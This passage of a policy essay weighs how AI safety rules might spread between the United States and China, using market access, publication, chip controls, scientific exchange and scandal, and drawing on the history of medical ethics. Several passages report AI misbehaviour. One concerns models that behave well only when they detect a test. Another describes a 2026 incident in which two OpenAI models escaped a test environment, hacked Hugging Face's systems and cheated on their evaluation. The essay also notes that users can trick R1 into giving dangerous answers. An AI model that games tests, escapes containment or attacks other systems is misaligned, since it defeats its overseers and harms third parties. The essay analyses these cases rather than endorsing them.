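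The historian Laura Stark makes a related point about self-regulation in an article summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Stark discusses history's lessons for AI regulation* (2023). For decades, American scientists and politicians argued more about who should enforce the rules than about what the rules should be. Henry Beecher, whose 1966 article exposed unethical experiments, opposed government regulation. He told Harvard colleagues in 1958 that the questions were too complex for rigid rules in most cases, and he trusted a responsible investigator more than a consent form. He lost the argument in 1974, when Congress passed the National Research Act. Stark sees a similar dispute in AI, where seven leading companies made voluntary commitments in 2023 and some industry leaders asked for regulation on terms the companies would set.

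On this reading, AI in 2019 closely resembled American medical research before 1974. The European Union and several American states have since adopted binding law. Mittelstadt allowed that principles could succeed if regulation created clear duties to users, and he proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems. AI regulators also have fewer organisations to watch than the FDA, which has thousands of foreign trial sites, whereas the 2026 safety index covers nine AI companies.

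His point about tested methods is harder to answer. A drug trial can show whether a tablet lowers blood pressure, but a model may behave well in a safety test because it detects that it is being tested.

Rivalry adds a difficulty that Mittelstadt does not discuss. A better consent form gives a rival no military advantage, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that some safety techniques also make models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improves both its safety and its performance. A government may therefore keep a safety method from a rival even if it wants the rival's models to be safer.

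How likely a route is to carry AI safety rules between the United States and China depends largely on what developers gain by complying, who can check that they comply, whether the rules cover secret work, and whether rivalry strengthens or weakens the route.

### Market access: which laws reach a Chinese developer?

The European Union has the strongest powers over market access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they supply the European market.

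The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer that publishes its model's weights is exempt from some paperwork, unless the model belongs to this group.

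California's law, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

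California's law defines a developer by revenue and the size of its models, wherever the company is based. It also treats letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so a developer that publishes its model's weights is still covered. The New York and Illinois laws seem likely to apply to Chinese companies on similar terms, but nobody has yet tested this in court.

Suppose a Beijing laboratory with $200 million in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. The model is above Europe's threshold, so the safety duties apply there, but the company and the model are both too small for California's law. Alibaba, which earns far more than $500 million a year, would have to meet California's main duties once it trained a large enough model and released it in California.

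The laboratory might also try to avoid the European duties by excluding the EU from its licence. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, the duties then pass to any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans, even though that company did not train the model.

Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe would be difficult. The Commission could order the laboratory to withdraw the model, and websites that host it in Europe would probably comply, but nobody could recall the copies already on users' computers.

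Chinese developers nevertheless have foreign revenue to lose. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July AI conference in Shanghai, that text models earn little in China and that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. Russian hospitals adopted good clinical practice because they too wanted foreign business. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the country's most advanced models. If China stopped its companies from selling these models abroad, foreign regulators would lose most of their influence over those companies.

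### Who would check?

The EU's evaluation unit has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), but it has some advantages over the FDA's inspectors. It has few developers to watch, and it can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it in Brussels without a visa or an appointment. But such testing doesn't let the unit see the training data or learn about an accident inside the company.

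On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expects developers to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply. Officials can question the representative when the developer is based outside the EU, for example in Hangzhou. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so he knows the process first-hand but also has a commercial interest in it.

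Safety rules mostly cannot reach secret work. The EU AI Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes. California goes somewhat further on unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. But China and the United States cannot inspect each other's military laboratories, and European regulators cannot inspect China's either.

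Europe has one political advantage as a source of rules because American and Chinese companies can follow European law without either country accepting the other's. A company that has already written a safety framework for Brussels can also publish it at home at little extra cost. But the US government opposes international regulation. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement anyway, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. European critics complain that the Commission enforces its own law too slowly and with too few resources.

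### What did *Nature* get from DeepSeek?

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review at a journal. Eight experts reviewed the paper and found too little information about safety tests, including how easily someone could make the model unsafe. DeepSeek added a section explaining how it had evaluated R1's safety and compared it with competing models.

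The published paper warns that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous answers, such as plans for making explosives, and that anyone who retrains the public weights can weaken its protections. It rates the model on its own as moderately safe, roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are unusually frank statements from a company that had still not published a safety framework in 2026. DeepSeek made them to publish a paper in a British journal, without a government order.

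But the review came too late to affect the release, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights in January 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. *Nature* could ask for a test plan dated before the model's release, modeled on the rule on trial registration, but a developer that had not written one would send its paper elsewhere.

AI conferences demand less. NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out its checklist, which includes a question on whether the authors have put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer no if they give a reason. ICML, another leading conference, requires a statement on the work's broader impact, but its template includes a ready-made sentence for authors who think there is nothing particular to discuss. Authors can therefore easily comply without thinking about their work's impact.

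Publication helps a young laboratory attract researchers and prove that its results are real. It matters much less to a company with millions of customers, which can announce a model on its own website and decide what to disclose. A drug company can't do the same, because it needs a regulator's approval before it can sell anything. A publication rule also has no effect on a model that a developer keeps secret.

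Rivalry can also damage journals and conferences as a route for safety rules. In May 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a US-based professional society, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers because of US sanctions. It lifted the ban within days, after Chinese scientists protested. If journals and conferences exclude Chinese researchers for political reasons, they cannot expect those researchers to follow their safety rules.

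### Do chip controls make Chinese AI less safe?

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and blacklists some Chinese companies, which limits their access to American technology. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that these restrictions make AI more dangerous, because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on safety testing. They argued that Washington would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety.

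This argument has some merit, because testing takes computing power and engineers' time, and the controls make both scarcer. Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and engineers spend extra time adapting models to them. But the people who made the argument also wanted the chips, and Graylin and colleagues found that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying government rules, which they already consider burdensome. A laboratory with that attitude would probably use more chips to train a stronger model. xAI, an American company that the controls do not restrict, still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba on the 2026 safety index.

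The claim that a shortage of computing power holds back safety work in Chinese laboratories would be more convincing if one of them published how much it uses for safety tests and promised them a fixed share of any new chips. Without such figures, a shortage could plausibly explain some missing tests, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of published safety frameworks, which take almost no computing power to write.

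The controls have a more basic weakness as a way to spread safety rules, because they are meant to slow Chinese AI and a company can't escape them by testing its models better. Soviet psychiatrists could rejoin their world association by admitting abuses and accepting inspection. Huawei has no comparable offer and considers its listing permanent, according to Graylin and colleagues. Alibaba and Tencent are still lobbying against designations they consider unjustified.

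Graylin proposes a trial in which Washington removes a few companies from the lists on conditions that could include publishing a safety framework and letting outsiders test new models. Sceptics object that the United States would be trading real technology for goodwill. The government could relist a company that broke its promises, but it could not take back what the company had learned in the meantime.

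Blacklists also make agreements harder to reach. Chinese participants in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. Researchers have been less divided than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China became the United States' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign authors.

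### Do safety rules deny technology to poorer countries?

In September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but the complaint extends beyond Chinese diplomacy. Poorer countries raised similar objections to some research ethics rules because richer countries had written them and could more easily afford to follow them.

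The complaint is strongest against export controls, which can keep a hospital in a restricted country from buying chips no matter how carefully it would use them. It is weaker against safety tests, because a model that passes them can still be sold or given away. But extensive testing is expensive, and Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet such requirements. The rules could therefore drive out cheap open models that poorer countries rely on.

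Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave the Security Council another argument for open models. When OpenAI's models attacked his company in July, safeguards on closed American models prevented them from helping his team defend it, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. This is good evidence that crude safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it does not show whether open models make everyone safer, because attackers can download them too.

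A safety rule would probably travel further if it came with practical help. Most of the non-governmental groups that sent comments to the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance ranked safety first, but governments gave priority to building their own capacity, according to Graylin and colleagues. China has responded to this demand, with Xi Jinping promising 5,000 places in AI training over five years for people from developing countries. American money for research ethics courses helped spread medical rules in a similar way, but the training Xi offered may teach Chinese priorities, which so far include little about severe risks.

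### What can rivals teach each other?

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies this kind of cooperation in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Both countries had an interest in preventing an accidental war. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, note that the early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

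More complicated safety systems are harder to pass on because engineers often need to work together to understand them, and might reveal secrets in the process. Ding therefore considers trust between scientists important. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly argues from the Soviet case that contact between experts now can make cooperation possible later.

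American and Chinese nuclear scientists had such contacts for decades. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. The United States led in all three and wanted to resume the scientific collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down because of their rivalry, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. Experts still meet unofficially, most recently at the centre in July.

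AI is a harder case than nuclear safety was because China is now a close competitor, so American laboratories have less to teach it and risk losing more by sharing what they know. But they could also learn from China. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on safety measures in these fields. The Chinese government can evidently enforce strict standards in a dangerous industry when it wants to.

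Unlike the other routes, learning can improve secret work. The Soviet Union could fit its own locks without letting Americans see its weapons. A Chinese military laboratory could likewise adopt a published method for supervising AI agents without telling anyone abroad, but then other countries could not confirm that it had done so.

### Which test methods are safe to share?

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and written protocols than on shared infrastructure or model evaluation. Verification means checking a claim that a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used. The risk of cooperating also varies within each field. The table applies their reasoning to six possible subjects, roughly in order of increasing risk.

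| Subject | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents and forms for reporting them | Very little, if both sides only write down what they already know |
| Tests for false or biased answers | Little |
| Proof of how much computing power a developer used | Details of chips and security, if inspectors enter a data centre |
| Software for running tests | Tools that also help to build models, and a chance to hide a back door |
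| Tests for help with weapons or hacking | Sensitive knowledge, and a score that shows progress towards a dangerous ability |
| Techniques that draw out a model's best performance | A direct way to improve its own models |

The last row is less obvious than the others. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to get the best performance out of it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built this instruction into their products. A laboratory that shares such a technique for safety reasons also helps its competitor build a better model.

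RAND advises the United States to avoid technical cooperation and focus on risk-management protocols and incident reporting. This is sensible for the first talks, but politics complicates it. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese officials and laboratories pay little attention to the danger that AI might escape human control. They seem more open to cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, but tests of whether AI can help with these are among the hardest to share.

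The two countries could get around this by keeping their test questions secret and agreeing on what counts as a dangerous result. Suppose they agreed that a developer must not release a model that helps a novice complete most steps in making a nerve agent. American and Chinese testers could each use their own questions, then tell the other side only whether a model had passed. Each country would still have to trust the other's testers. Researchers have built early versions of secure environments that let outsiders run a test without revealing its contents, which could reduce the need for trust.

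China now has organisations that could do this work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a system that tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. But the laboratory also builds models, so it would be judging its competitors. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can require DeepSeek or Alibaba to give it access to models before release. An American official would have reason to question how much a pass from the laboratory means.

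Some participants in Shanghai suggested a looser arrangement, in which each country keeps its own law but both use the same terms and forms to report incidents. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters while the two navies remained adversaries and without requiring them to agree on anything else. The precedent fits incident reports better than safety tests, because it dealt with manoeuvres that both captains could see, and a government cannot see what happens in a foreign laboratory.

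### Could an AI scandal do what medical scandals did?

Scandals led to many of the medical laws, but seldom by themselves. Researchers had published results from the Tuskegee study in scientific journals for years without causing an outcry. Stark points out that the newspaper reports gave Congress a reason to finish legislation it was already preparing.

An incident in July 2026 may be such a scandal for AI. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their evaluation. Stan calls it the first documented case of an autonomous AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems.

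The attack had some political effect. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, Yicai reported. By October, after more incidents over the summer, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had called for an international body to monitor AI safety. But President Trump called the existential risk from AI a "hoax" and told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

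It was a weaker scandal than Tuskegee. The immediate victim was a company, and voters had no group of injured people to pity. People also drew opposite conclusions from it. Delangue argued for open models, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for shared incident reporting. After Tuskegee, hardly anyone defended withholding penicillin, and the remedy was fairly obvious.

An accident that killed people would get far more attention, but it might not produce rules that both rivals accept. Medical scandals mostly changed the law in the country where they happened or the country whose researchers were responsible. The United States dismissed the Soviet trial of Unit 731 members as propaganda. If someone used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Congress would be more likely to ban Chinese models than to adopt a safety rule with Beijing.

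Separate accidents in each country might do more to spread safety rules. An American company and a Chinese one could each lose control of an agent, and both governments could then require similar tests, much as Germany and Soviet Russia both required consent after doctors had injured patients. But the public has to learn of the accidents first. A free press exposed the Tuskegee study, and a foreign journalist exposed the gene-edited babies, but a laboratory that discovers its own accident can often keep it quiet.

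Rules written after a scandal also tend to address the specific harms it exposed. The American research regulations of the 1970s protected people who took part in experiments but largely left out those whose genetic data researchers used. According to Stark, the government did not substantially update the regulations until 2017. A similar delay in AI would leave regulators guarding against a kind of accident that models no longer cause, while newer models fail in other ways.

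### The routes side by side

| Route | Medical record | What an AI developer gains | Who can check, and reach into secret work | Effect of rivalry | AI prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Spread good clinical practice to Russia and China, with few foreign inspections | Customers abroad | Regulators can test released models but rarely reach secret work | Weakens it if a government closes its market or bans exports | Good for companies that sell abroad |
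| Publication | Quickly increased trial registration, though often late | Prestige and new researchers | Reviewers and readers, with no reach into secret work | Weakens it if sanctions exclude authors or reviewers | Modest, since companies can do without journals |
| Exclusion | Gave Soviet psychiatrists a reason to admit abuses; effect on Chinese organ sources unclear | Access to chips, but only if Washington offers it for safer conduct | The excluding government, if the company admits testers | Makes exclusion more likely and an offer to end it less likely | Poor under the current controls |
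| Learning and training | Improved practice at some institutions, but could not guarantee ethical research | Better tests and fewer accidents | Can improve secret work, but outsiders cannot confirm it | Weakens it most for tests of weapons and hacking | Good for protocols and incident reports, poor for sensitive tests |
| Scandal | Prompted many national laws, often after long delays | Less blame and less risk of a harsher law | Journalists, victims and courts, if the accident becomes public | Can turn a rival's accident into propaganda | Fair for national laws, poor for joint rules |
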